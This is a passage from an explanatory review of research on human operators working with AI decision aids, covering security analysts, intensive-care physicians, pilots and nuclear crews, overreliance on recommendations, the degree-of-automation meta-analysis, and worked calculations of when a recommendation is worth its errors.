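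Written summaries pass on an interpretation, often to someone who will never open the logs. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested whether language models could summarise an investigation for managers, auditors and lawyers, in experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* that summaries the models wrote alone frequently omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked on the summaries with the model, they were more readable and consistent and took less effort. An analyst who has just finished the investigation can notice omissions that an auditor who receives only the summary cannot.

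A newer deployment went further and let the AI investigate. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts and built an assistant. For each alert, or ticket, the assistant searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device involved, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the centre's systems but can't change them. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026.

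The operators kept all or part of the AI's text on 91% of the tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67%. The published counts also show which verdicts they changed.

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

These analysts rejected some of the assistant's interpretations, most often because of what they knew about the local network. Fifteen of the 26 alerts that moved from uncertain to benign involved a connection to a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The assistant treated each one as an anomaly, but the analysts knew that students on this network regularly set up such connections.

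In another case, the alert's reference section linked to a known piece of malware purely as documentation, and the assistant reported the malware as though it had found it on the machine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. Most of the other outright disagreements were matters of judgement, such as how much to worry about an attack that the firewall had already blocked.

But 34 of the 36 changes made the verdict less alarming, and no analyst overturned any of the 38 "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody re-investigated the tickets independently, so the study can't show whether the analysts would have caught a real attack that the assistant had labelled harmless. The kind of local knowledge they used is good for explaining why an alarming alert is harmless, which analysts don't need to do when the assistant has already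 called it benign.

Analysts also deleted the assistant's expressions of doubt from 26 reports before filing them. They had often resolved the doubt themselves, but anyone who reads the closed ticket sees only the firmer conclusion.

Analysts were reluctant to use the assistant until they could see its evidence. At first it reported search results as text, and although the text was accurate, analysts brought it only three tickets in the first four weeks. Banstola and colleagues then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and its share of the centre's tickets rose to 47.9% over the last four weeks. Other improvements and growing familiarity probably contributed, but the analysts had good reason to prefer screenshots. Separate software captures them from the original page, whereas the model writes the text and could invent a result. The assistant once named a suspicious web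 address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and the analyst discovered that it was invented by asking where it had come from.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and asked them to rate five risks of language models. The practitioners worried more about people accepting a model's output too readily than about people rejecting it. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews, mainly because it could let a real attack through. Most wanted models for repetitive work such as reports and rejected them for core decisions, including incident analysis. One manager said that when a model works well, people might skip a review because skipping is easier, and then skip it again.

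These are opinions, and several concern events that had not yet happened. Some participants admitted that they don't always check a model's output. Some also argued that only experts can reliably spot its errors, but others valued the models most as help for junior staff, and a beginner who needs the log explained is poorly placed to notice that the explanation is wrong.

### Eight kinds of information about a patient with sepsis

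Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Intensive-care physicians treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids or vasopressors, which are drugs that raise it, and may later give diuretics to remove excess fluid. Guidelines leave much of this to the physician's judgement. Sivaraman and colleagues used these treatment decisions to study how information from an AI affects a physician's reasoning before they decide.

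Twenty-five fellows, qualified doctors completing specialist training in intensive care, each worked through four difficult cases drawn from real patient records while thinking aloud, three with an AI display and one without. The software found the 100 past patients most similar to the case and based all its information on them. A 40% risk of needing vasopressors, for example, meant that about 40 of those 100 patients had later received them. Seven different displays combined eight kinds of information.

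| Information shown | Effect on the physicians' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | None that the researchers observed |
| Unusual features | Sent physicians back to the record to resolve contradictory signs |
| Risk score | High or low scores could add confidence in a plan; middling ones encouraged small trial treatments |
| Difference in risk between treatment plans | Could tip the choice between plausible plans; finding no difference reassured some physicians that either was acceptable |
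| How often other clinicians had chosen a plan | Common choices reassured; rare ones caused second thoughts |
| Whether most clinicians had chosen the same plan | Agreement could tip a choice; disagreement suggested that there was no single right answer |
| Mention of a plan | Led physicians to consider it |
| A recommended plan | Physicians accepted, adjusted or rejected it, sometimes working out new reasons as they did so |

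The first three kinds of information describe the patient and propose no treatment. A result from one of them suggests that an interpretation does not settle the action. For a patient the researchers called Deborah, the display flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no valve disease. The flag seemed to favour giving less fluid, but it prompted four of the five physicians who saw it to look for further evidence. They concluded that the old problem had resolved and judged that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than one litre.

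Mentioning a treatment had a more direct effect. In the case of "Richard", who was retaining fluid and needed more and more oxygen, every display mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Of the six who worked without AI, one considered them. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. However, one physician said the idea would not necessarily have come up unless Richard's breathing had worsened. A display can therefore add an option that the operator would have missed, which is the reverse of what happened with the hidden maintenance crew on the overloaded line.

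Physicians often rejected what the AI implied, usually because they had their own explanation of the patient's condition. When the display indicated that one woman would do best without fluids or vasopressors, a physician who disagreed looked for the reason she needed them and arrived at hepatorenal syndrome, kidney failure caused by liver disease. In Klein's terms, the physician had recognised a different type of case, with its own usual treatment. Physicians rarely accepted AI information that conflicted with their first assessment, and did so only after something surprising in it had led them to reassess the patient.

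The researchers did not measure the quality of the decisions, so the study doesn't show which kinds of information make treatment better. The displays also combined several kinds of information, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to any one of them. The comparisons between treatment plans need particular care. Doctors tend to give stronger treatment to sicker patients, so a plan can look dangerous in past records because of who received it. A physician who chooses between plans because of such a difference may be mistaking a pattern in other doctors' decisions for an effect of the drug.

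### Judging an analysis made by someone else

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, make the general case against handing interpretation to an AI. They argue that the AI usually observes and orients, and may also propose a decision, while the human serves as a safety check at the end. Having taken no part in the earlier steps, the human has little or no situation awareness with which to judge the result. An explanation from the AI doesn't fully fix this, because the human has to work backwards from the AI's suggestion to facts they never observed. Srivastava et al. expect a human in this position to rely too heavily on the AI.

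One possible remedy is to give people background information before they assess the situation. An online experiment tested this in two phases with 90 participants each. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to approve or abort a probe's landing. Some began with charts of the proposed trajectory. Others first saw three screens about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of this group also had to answer questions about what they had seen. An AI gave its opinion on whether to land. Its opinion was always correct in the first phase and correct 60% of the time in the second. People who received the background information first made better initial and final judgements and were better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

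The result supports giving operators a view of the situation that doesn't come only through the AI's conclusion. It is weaker evidence about whether they can form that view at work, because the participants had no time limit and only three background screens to read. An analyst with a thousand alerts or a physician responsible for ten unstable patients doesn't have time to study each case this way, and without AI might understand the situation poorly or hardly at all.

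The reply rests on the claim that overloaded operators most need help with interpretation. One person interviewed by Thurner and colleagues could not understand a log from an unfamiliar wireless controller until a language model, given the device's manual, explained it. In the university security centre, analysts spent much of each shift copying values from one system to another, and only a small part judging what they had found. Hahn and colleagues spent six months inside a multinational company's security team and built tools with its analysts for similar work, including tracing the root cause of an incident. The analysts were sceptical at first, but they came to use the tools and kept using them. Google staff wrote incident summaries 51% faster with generative AI, and Google (2024) reports that quality also improved.

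The two positions conflict less over some kinds of interpretation than others. Explaining an unfamiliar command or fetching the records relevant to an alert can give an operator more to judge with. A verdict gives the operator less, unless it comes with the evidence and the operator has time to examine it. The university's assistant provided both kinds of interpretation, and analysts kept most of its text but changed a third of its verdicts.

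Operators may or may not use the time they save to think harder about the case. Two of the three heaviest users of the university's assistant closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. They estimated that tickets took them 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively, by hand. The first said the assistant left more time to examine a ticket in depth. By the last two weeks of the study, the same analyst reported no longer working on tickets without it.

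## When AI recommends an action

An operator who receives only a diagnosis still has to think of an action. This takes time, but it can also expose a wrong diagnosis, because an operator who can't find a remedy that fits the facts has a reason to doubt the stated cause. If the AI also proposes the action, the operator's job is to check the proposal, but the operator can finish the task just by agreeing. An "accepted" entry in the log doesn't show how long the check took.

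A recommendation also includes a judgement about what matters. In the overloaded line example, switching connections relieved one line by loading another more heavily, while paying the wind farm would have avoided that extra load but cost money. Recommending switching implies that the second line's lost safety margin matters less than the money saved. Two operators who agree about what is wrong with the grid could reasonably disagree about that judgement, which the screen would not show them.

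An AI that recommends actions can also choose the wrong one after a correct diagnosis. If it finds the right cause in 95% of cases, and picks a suitable action in 95% of those, it gets both right in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). But an operator with seconds to act may have no time to work out a response, so a recommendation that is usually right could be more useful than a perfect diagnosis.

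### Status and command displays for icing

Ice can cause a stall in an aircraft's wings or in its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Pilots normally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but this can make a tailplane stall worse. The two are hard to tell apart because pilots can't see the tailplane, and 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who answered a survey said they detected and diagnosed icing mainly by looking for it.

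Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two displays for helping pilots respond to icing. The status display automated information analysis by showing where the ice was, and left the response to the pilot. The command display automated action selection by recommending a response. The researchers randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to the status display, the command display or neither, with nine in each group. Every pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. The displays were right only 70% of the time.

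Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance more with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the drop in performance came mainly from pilots who followed the display even though it contradicted what they could feel of the aircraft's movement.

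Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. The project's researchers thought a command display might be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, such as just before a stall, even if it sometimes led to the wrong action. They favoured the status display where a wrong action would be very harmful or the pilot had more time.

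The study had only nine pilots per group, and few designers would install a display that is wrong almost one time in three. But the low reliability also makes the result more striking, because the pilots had many chances to learn that the display made mistakes and still followed it against the evidence of their own senses.

Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), who studied simulated military command decisions. One aid organised information, and three others supported the decision itself to different extents. Accurate advice from any of the four aids improved performance. Inaccurate advice made decisions less accurate than they were with no aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid named a single best decision.

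### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated space capsule

Manzey and colleagues ran an experiment with 56 engineering students, who managed the air supply of a simulated space capsule. Nine kinds of fault, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, could occur in the oxygen and nitrogen systems. When an alarm went off, the student had to find the cause, choose the matching repair from a menu, and then control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

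After a day of training, the researchers randomly put 14 students into each of four groups. One group worked without an aid. The second received a diagnosis of each fault, and the third received the diagnosis with a list of recommended actions. The fourth group's aid also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, each with six faults, and the aids were available only in the middle three. The aids diagnosed all 18 faults in those blocks correctly, but misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

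| Group | Average time to identify a fault with the aid | Students who got the seventh fault wrong | Control of oxygen by hand, last block against first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | No aid to use | 1 of 14 | Outside the comparison |
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 | Better |
| Diagnosis and recommendation | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 | Better |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and execution | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse |

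The differences between the three aided groups on the seventh fault could easily be due to chance. Students overrelied on the aid about as often when it only diagnosed as when it also recommended, which conflicts with the icing result. This may be because each cause had its own repair. A student who accepted the diagnosis had already made the most important choice, and the recommendation added only instructions for keeping the air supply stable in the meantime. Klein's account of expert decisions implies the same result for any job in which the response follows directly from the type of problem.

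Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had in earlier blocks, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways to make this error: a person may skip some of the checks, notice a contradiction and dismiss it, or look at the contradicting value without taking it in. Software that makes operators open the evidence before accepting a proposal would help only with skipped checks.

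Students did skip some checks, most often where checking was laborious. For the most difficult faults, they had to intervene in the system to rule out a second possible cause. The group whose aid carried out the actions tended to look at the right readings but skip this test. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, 21% to 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, checked it less. Showing people a few failures in advance therefore seems useful, though they may still look at the right information without taking it in.

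Students still made fewer errors overall with the aids. Aided students identified about 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, compared with 91% for the group without an aid. Over 18 faults, that is about 1.6 fewer errors per student. On the seventh fault, which the aids misdiagnosed, 43% of aided students went wrong compared with 7% of the others, which adds about 0.36 errors per student. The aids would have done more harm than good only if a mistake on the misdiagnosed fault were more than about 4.5 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary one (1.62 / 0.36).

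Another experiment with essentially the same task found an advantage for a very high degree of automation. Lorenz and colleagues (2002), as Manzey and colleagues report, compared an aid that diagnosed and recommended with one that also acted unless the operator vetoed it. People with the second aid did better when the aid later broke down, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the veto gave them a fixed interval to check them, people with the other aid were under different time pressure, and everyone improved with practice, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the automation.

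### Pooling 18 experiments

Single experiments of this size can't settle the matter, so researchers have combined their results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend the best-known meta-analysis, published in 2014. They expected a higher degree of automation (DOA) to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. The name "lumberjack effect" comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

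The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The original papers seldom reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by a result, such as how well people performed. Two conditions tied in the second ranking unless the difference between their results was statistically significant.

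A statistic called Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It compares the conditions in pairs. If the more automated condition has the better result in every pair, tau is +1, and if it has the worse result in every pair, tau is −1. The space-capsule experiment shows how this works for return-to-manual performance. The diagnosis and recommendation groups tie. The group whose aid carried out the actions did worse than each of them, so two of the three pairs count against automation and none count in favour. The usual correction for ties gives

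tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

The denominator combines the three pairs that differ in automation with the two that differ in result. The researchers then averaged tau over all experiments that measured a given outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance, after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
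| Workload as reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported. The harm after a breakdown is less certain. A one-tailed test gives a probability of 0.03 that chance alone would produce an average so far below zero, but it ignores the possibility that automation improves return-to-manual performance. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two.

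Because the method uses only ranks, tau measures how consistently an outcome gets worse, not how much worse it gets. An aid that makes people two seconds slower after a breakdown can score −1, the same as one that makes them crash. A small experiment that misses a real effect scores zero and pulls the average towards no effect. These two weaknesses can distort the result in opposite directions, and the averages don't show which matters more.

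### The disputed boundary between analysis and selection

The meta-analysis is best known for its separate analysis of the six experiments in which automation went from supporting information analysis to supporting action selection. In this subset, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers concluded that the harm is most likely to appear at this transition. Their explanation was that choosing actions helps operators keep track of the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. Where a breakdown would be serious, they recommended that operators keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

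The return-to-manual value of −0.90 indicates a strong relationship, but only two of the six experiments contributed to it: the space-capsule experiment, at −0.82, and an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), at −1. Their average is −0.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The other four, including the icing and military command experiments, contributed to the routine figure but had no return-to-manual result. The two experiments that did have one come from the same research group in Berlin, and two members of that group were among the four people who did the meta-analysis. This is no sign of bad faith, but no independent team has replicated the result within this set.

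The drop also occurs at a different point in the space-capsule experiment. As the calculation of its tau shows, students who had received recommendations returned to manual work just as well as students who had received only diagnoses. Only students whose aid had carried out the actions did worse, and Manzey and colleagues call that effect weak. This experiment therefore supports a boundary between selecting an action and implementing it, which leaves only one experiment supporting a boundary between analysis and selection.

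The same two experiments account for much of the general result. Without them, the average for return-to-manual performance across the other seven is about −0.17, half the published value.

None of this shows that recommendations are harmless. An aid can break down, so that the operator has to work without it, or it can keep running and give wrong advice. Return-to-manual performance only measures how operators cope with breakdowns. The icing and military command experiments, which best support a difference between diagnosing and recommending, tested wrong advice and found that a wrong recommendation does more damage than wrong information. The space-capsule experiment did not find this. Wrong advice is probably the more common problem for an operator with modern AI, and a breakdown is easier to notice.

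### Nuclear power plant crews

Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that all but four of the 18 experiments used only students, and that some of the other participants in those four were not experts in their task. In these four experiments, they found little sign of the trade-off. More automation improved routine performance for Sarter and Schroeder's pilots, worsened it for military personnel routing drones, and had no significant effect in the other two experiments. They found no effect on situation awareness in any of the three experiments that measured it.

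Small samples weaken this argument. The drone-routing experiment had six participants, and another of the four experiments had three per condition. With so few participants, a finding of no significant effect is weak evidence that there is no effect. Still, anyone who wants to design control rooms around a laboratory result has the burden of showing that it holds there.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that a single scale of automation is useful to designers. They cite an FAA working group that found several airlines had first given pilots rigidly defined levels of automation. The airlines later dropped the levels because pilots switch functions such as the autopilot and automatic throttle on and off separately, and the combinations don't form a simple order. At a workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

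In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with professionals in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight licensed crews worked through procedures with a computerised system at four degrees of automation, from manual upwards. In each scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which the crew could deal with by closing a second valve in the same line. The plant then suffered a disturbance, followed by an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both events brought the relief system into use, so the stuck valve became a problem again.

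The crews handled the fault no worse with a higher degree of automation, and their workload did not change. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because a valve in the plant failed while the aid that the crews were using did not. If an aid helps people manage faults and keeps working, more of it should do no harm. This is a good objection for wrong advice, which the experiment did not examine. It is less clear-cut for breakdowns, because the automation could not continue once the stuck valve prevented the conditions for the next step of the procedure from being met. Some defenders of the lumberjack effect also accept that a plant fault is a fair test, since many real automation problems begin with a fault elsewhere.

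They also criticised the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The criticism is convincing, and it makes the reported improvement in situation awareness the weakest part of the study. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure as a way to avoid interrupting crews during an emergency, and say that no measure of situation awareness has been validated enough in this kind of work.

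Eight crews could also be too few to detect a difference. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning addressed this by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. This gave them a 94% chance of detecting the kind of effect they were looking for, and they again found none on response time (P = 0.78) or task performance (P = 0.70). That is much better evidence than the original eight measurements per condition.

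The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it can't show whether the crews gained anything from the automation. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning think this could reflect unfamiliarity with a new system or a dislike of automation. They may be right, but experienced operators' sense that they are losing track deserves some weight when the test that contradicts it covers only one type of fault.

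The argument continued in 2024, when critics of the nuclear study pointed to accidents. Gawron (2019) documented 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and one review of the list classed 58% as cases in which pilots had lost track of what was happening. These cases show that the problem occurs among professionals outside laboratories, but not that more automation makes it more likely, because the list leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident and flights on which pilots made errors without it.

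The disagreement may also arise partly because aids fail differently in the laboratory and the workplace. Experimenters usually make an aid fail at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Real aids tend to fail in particular circumstances, and experienced operators can learn to recognise some of them, as the analysts in the university security centre did with the assistant that flagged a service students commonly used. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate overreliance among experts when the failures are familiar, but experts have little advantage over student participants when a failure is new.

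Better displays might also help. According to slides on the NASA Engineering and Safety Center's academy site, which also describe the lumberjack effect, transparency supports situation awareness and can reduce the problems that occur when automation fails. The meta-analysis found no such effect from displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

### When a recommendation is worth its errors

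Recommendations may be worth having even if they cause larger losses when they are wrong. That depends on how often the aid is wrong, how much the operator's performance changes when the aid is right and when it is wrong, and how much harm the errors do. For example, the designer of a hypothetical aid that is right 95% of the time could have it show either a diagnosis alone or a diagnosis with a recommended action.

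| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides correctly when the aid is right | 90% | 96% |
| Operator decides correctly when the aid is wrong | 70% | 40% |
| Correct decisions overall | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| Errors per 1,000 cases while the aid is right | 95 | 38 |
| Errors per 1,000 cases while the aid is wrong | 15 | 30 |

Overall accuracy with the recommendation is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.932. In every 1,000 cases, the recommendation prevents 57 errors when the aid is right and adds 15 when it is wrong, a net advantage of about four percentage points.

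If all errors are equally harmful, the recommendation is clearly better. But suppose an error made while the aid is wrong does k times as much harm as a routine error. The recommendation leads to 57 fewer routine errors but 15 more errors while the aid is wrong, so it is better only if k is below 57 / 15 = 3.8. At k = 10, the diagnosis-only display does as much harm as 95 + 150 = 245 routine errors, and the display with the recommendation does as much as 38 + 300 = 338.

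Errors made while the aid is wrong could well do more harm than other errors. Software trained on past cases is more likely to be wrong about unusual ones, and unusual situations can be dangerous in themselves. They can also be harmless, such as an odd but innocent connection on a company network, in which case k could be below one. An average over all failures would hide the difference between dangerous and harmless cases.

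The break-even point depends heavily on the aid's reliability. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right, g the improvement in the operator's accuracy in those cases, and l the loss in the others. Then the recommendation is better if

k < (r × g) / ((1 − r) × l).

Here g is 0.06 and l is 0.30. At the 70% reliability of the icing displays, the recommendation would be better only if an error during a failure did less than 0.47 times as much harm as a routine one, so it would be worse even if all errors were equally harmful. If they were, the recommendation would be better above a reliability of about 83%. At 99%, it is better unless an error during a failure does more than 19.8 times as much harm as a routine one.

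People may check a more reliable aid less carefully, which would make l larger. In this example, that effect can't cancel the gain from higher reliability. Even if operators with the 99% aid followed every wrong recommendation, so that their accuracy in those cases fell from 70% to zero, the limit would be 8.5, still more than twice the limit for the 95% aid. A 99% reliable aid can therefore be the better choice even if its operators catch none of its mistakes, provided those mistakes aren't catastrophic.

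The hardest number to obtain is the operator's 40% accuracy when the recommendation is wrong. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, an organisation needs about 92 cases in which the aid was wrong. If the aid is right 95% of the time, finding that many takes about 1,840 cases, and if it is right 99% of the time, about 9,200. Someone also has to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong, which is difficult when operators accepted them and nothing visibly went badly.

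## Whether the operator or the AI reasons first

An operator can reason forward, from the facts to a choice, or backward, by checking whether the facts support a choice already proposed. An AI that immediately shows its recommendation pushes the operator to reason backward, while one that waits or never recommends anything lets the operator reason forward.

The two directions can lead to different choices from the same information. In the overloaded line example, an operator who starts from the proposed switching action will check that it brings the line below its limit without overloading another, and will find that it does. The maintenance crew's early finish isn't an objection to switching, so the operator won't find it by looking for objections, even if the message is on the screen. An operator who starts by asking what could relieve the line has a reason to check whether the crew has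 finished.

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, name two common faults in medical diagnosis. Anchoring means holding on to a first impression despite later evidence against it, and premature closure means settling on a conclusion before considering all the necessary evidence. An early AI recommendation can cause both, as can the doctor's own first idea. Sokol and his co-authors note that both faults seem more common among experts. If the human reasons first, they may therefore simply anchor on their own idea instead of the AI's.

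The order also affects how strongly agreement between the operator and the AI suggests that their answer is right. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, an unaided operator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the operator answers first, they agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases, and 2.7% of those agreements are wrong (0.02 / 0.74). If the operator instead sees the AI's answer first, and accepts it in 95% of the cases where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, they agree in 91.5% of cases, and 6.6% of those agreements are wrong. The operator is now more accurate, at 89.5%, but a colleague who hears that the two agree should be less reassured than if the operator had answered first.

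*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the effect of order on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The AI stated whether each possible finding was present in an image and how confident it was. The radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's more closely when they saw its answers from the start than when they reasoned first. The AI was better than the radiologists at the task, but moving towards its answers helped them only marginally because they also followed its mistakes. Both orders took about the same time.

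### Early suggestions in flight planning

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather and other problems. Ten pilots sketched routes themselves while the computer filled in details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits, such as "light turbulence at most", and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both of these tools, but the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

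In the first of four cases given to every pilot, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area. One pilot with the sketching tool looked at the radar, drew one route to the north and another to the south, and moved the southern one further out in case the storm drifted beyond its forecast position. A pilot who could ask for routes also studied the radar and decided to go north before asking the computer, which then proposed much the same route. Both pilots formed a view of the weather before they saw a computer's route.

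The third case tested pilots on a flaw in the program, which treated forecasts as certain and so proposed a poor route. To reject it, a pilot had to remember that storms don't always follow the forecast, as the pilot with the two sketched routes had done unprompted. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report for NASA by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states that one of the three designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With ten pilots per design, that could be as few as four pilots instead of one, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

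The researchers called such a program brittle, meaning it fails in situations its designers did not foresee. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes keeping a person in the loop as the typical "safety valve" for brittleness. This depends on the person applying knowledge that the program lacks. The pilots all knew that forecasts are uncertain, but those who accepted the poor route failed to use that knowledge. More training in meteorology would not have fixed this failure.

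### Diverting a passenger jet

The most direct comparison of forward and backward support for operators also comes from aviation. When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots must choose another airport. Many airlines teach pilots to do this with a forward procedure called FOR-DEC, in which they establish the facts, list the options, weigh risks and benefits, and pause before they decide.

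Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave 32 professional pilots from four German airlines a flight simulator and a tablet that showed nearby airports on a map and in a table. The table listed runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

- The version without AI showed the map and table once an emergency began.
- The recommendation version also ranked the airports at that point, marked up to three as recommended, and coloured the criteria they barely met or failed in yellow or red.
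- The continuous version was available throughout the flight. It highlighted possible problems at each airport and adjusted the highlights to the emergency, but recommended nothing.
- The combined version gave continuous hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a hand-tuned scoring formula, but it weighed so many criteria that a pilot could not easily tell why one airport scored higher than another.

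All pilots faced the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed on the climb out of Geneva, and the tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice meant to build trust. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the tool recommended Casablanca. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI, since it was about ten minutes closer. The researchers had expected pilots to resist the recommendation, because pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred to stay in Europe.

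In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but had no information on traffic. Every other flight bound for Hamburg also had to divert, and Hanover was filling up, as it had in the real incident the researchers based the scenario on. They told any pilot who brought up traffic that Hanover was running out of capacity. They counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

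| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Risk relative to no AI (95% confidence interval) | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) | 5 of 8 |

Recommendations probably made pilots less likely to think of traffic. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as six against one with a probability of 0.02 on a one-tailed test, or about 0.04 on a two-tailed test. But the intervals are wide, and the true increase in risk could be anything from none to very large. The evidence for differences among the three AI versions is much weaker. If recommendations and continuous hints were equally risky, a gap of at least six against four in that direction would arise about 30% of the time.

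The last column also qualifies the result. Two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover only because they preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer. If we count only the pilots who thought of the traffic, the combined version did as well as no AI. The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and looked for options themselves.

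Even without a recommendation, highlighting a true but minor fact was enough to change which airport looked best to pilots, which is a form of framing. The tool marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many who saw the red mark also judged the runways acceptable, but found the mark hard to ignore. One said they had looked at Hanover partly for that reason.

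Pilots with recommendations decided no faster than pilots with hints. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner on average than those without AI, pilots with continuous hints 99 seconds sooner, and pilots with both 119 seconds sooner. The 85-second difference falls just short of the usual 5% standard for significance. In the medical emergency, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, with an interval from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. Pilots without AI were about as fast as those with either form alone. When Hamburg closed and nobody was in a hurry, decision times did not differ.

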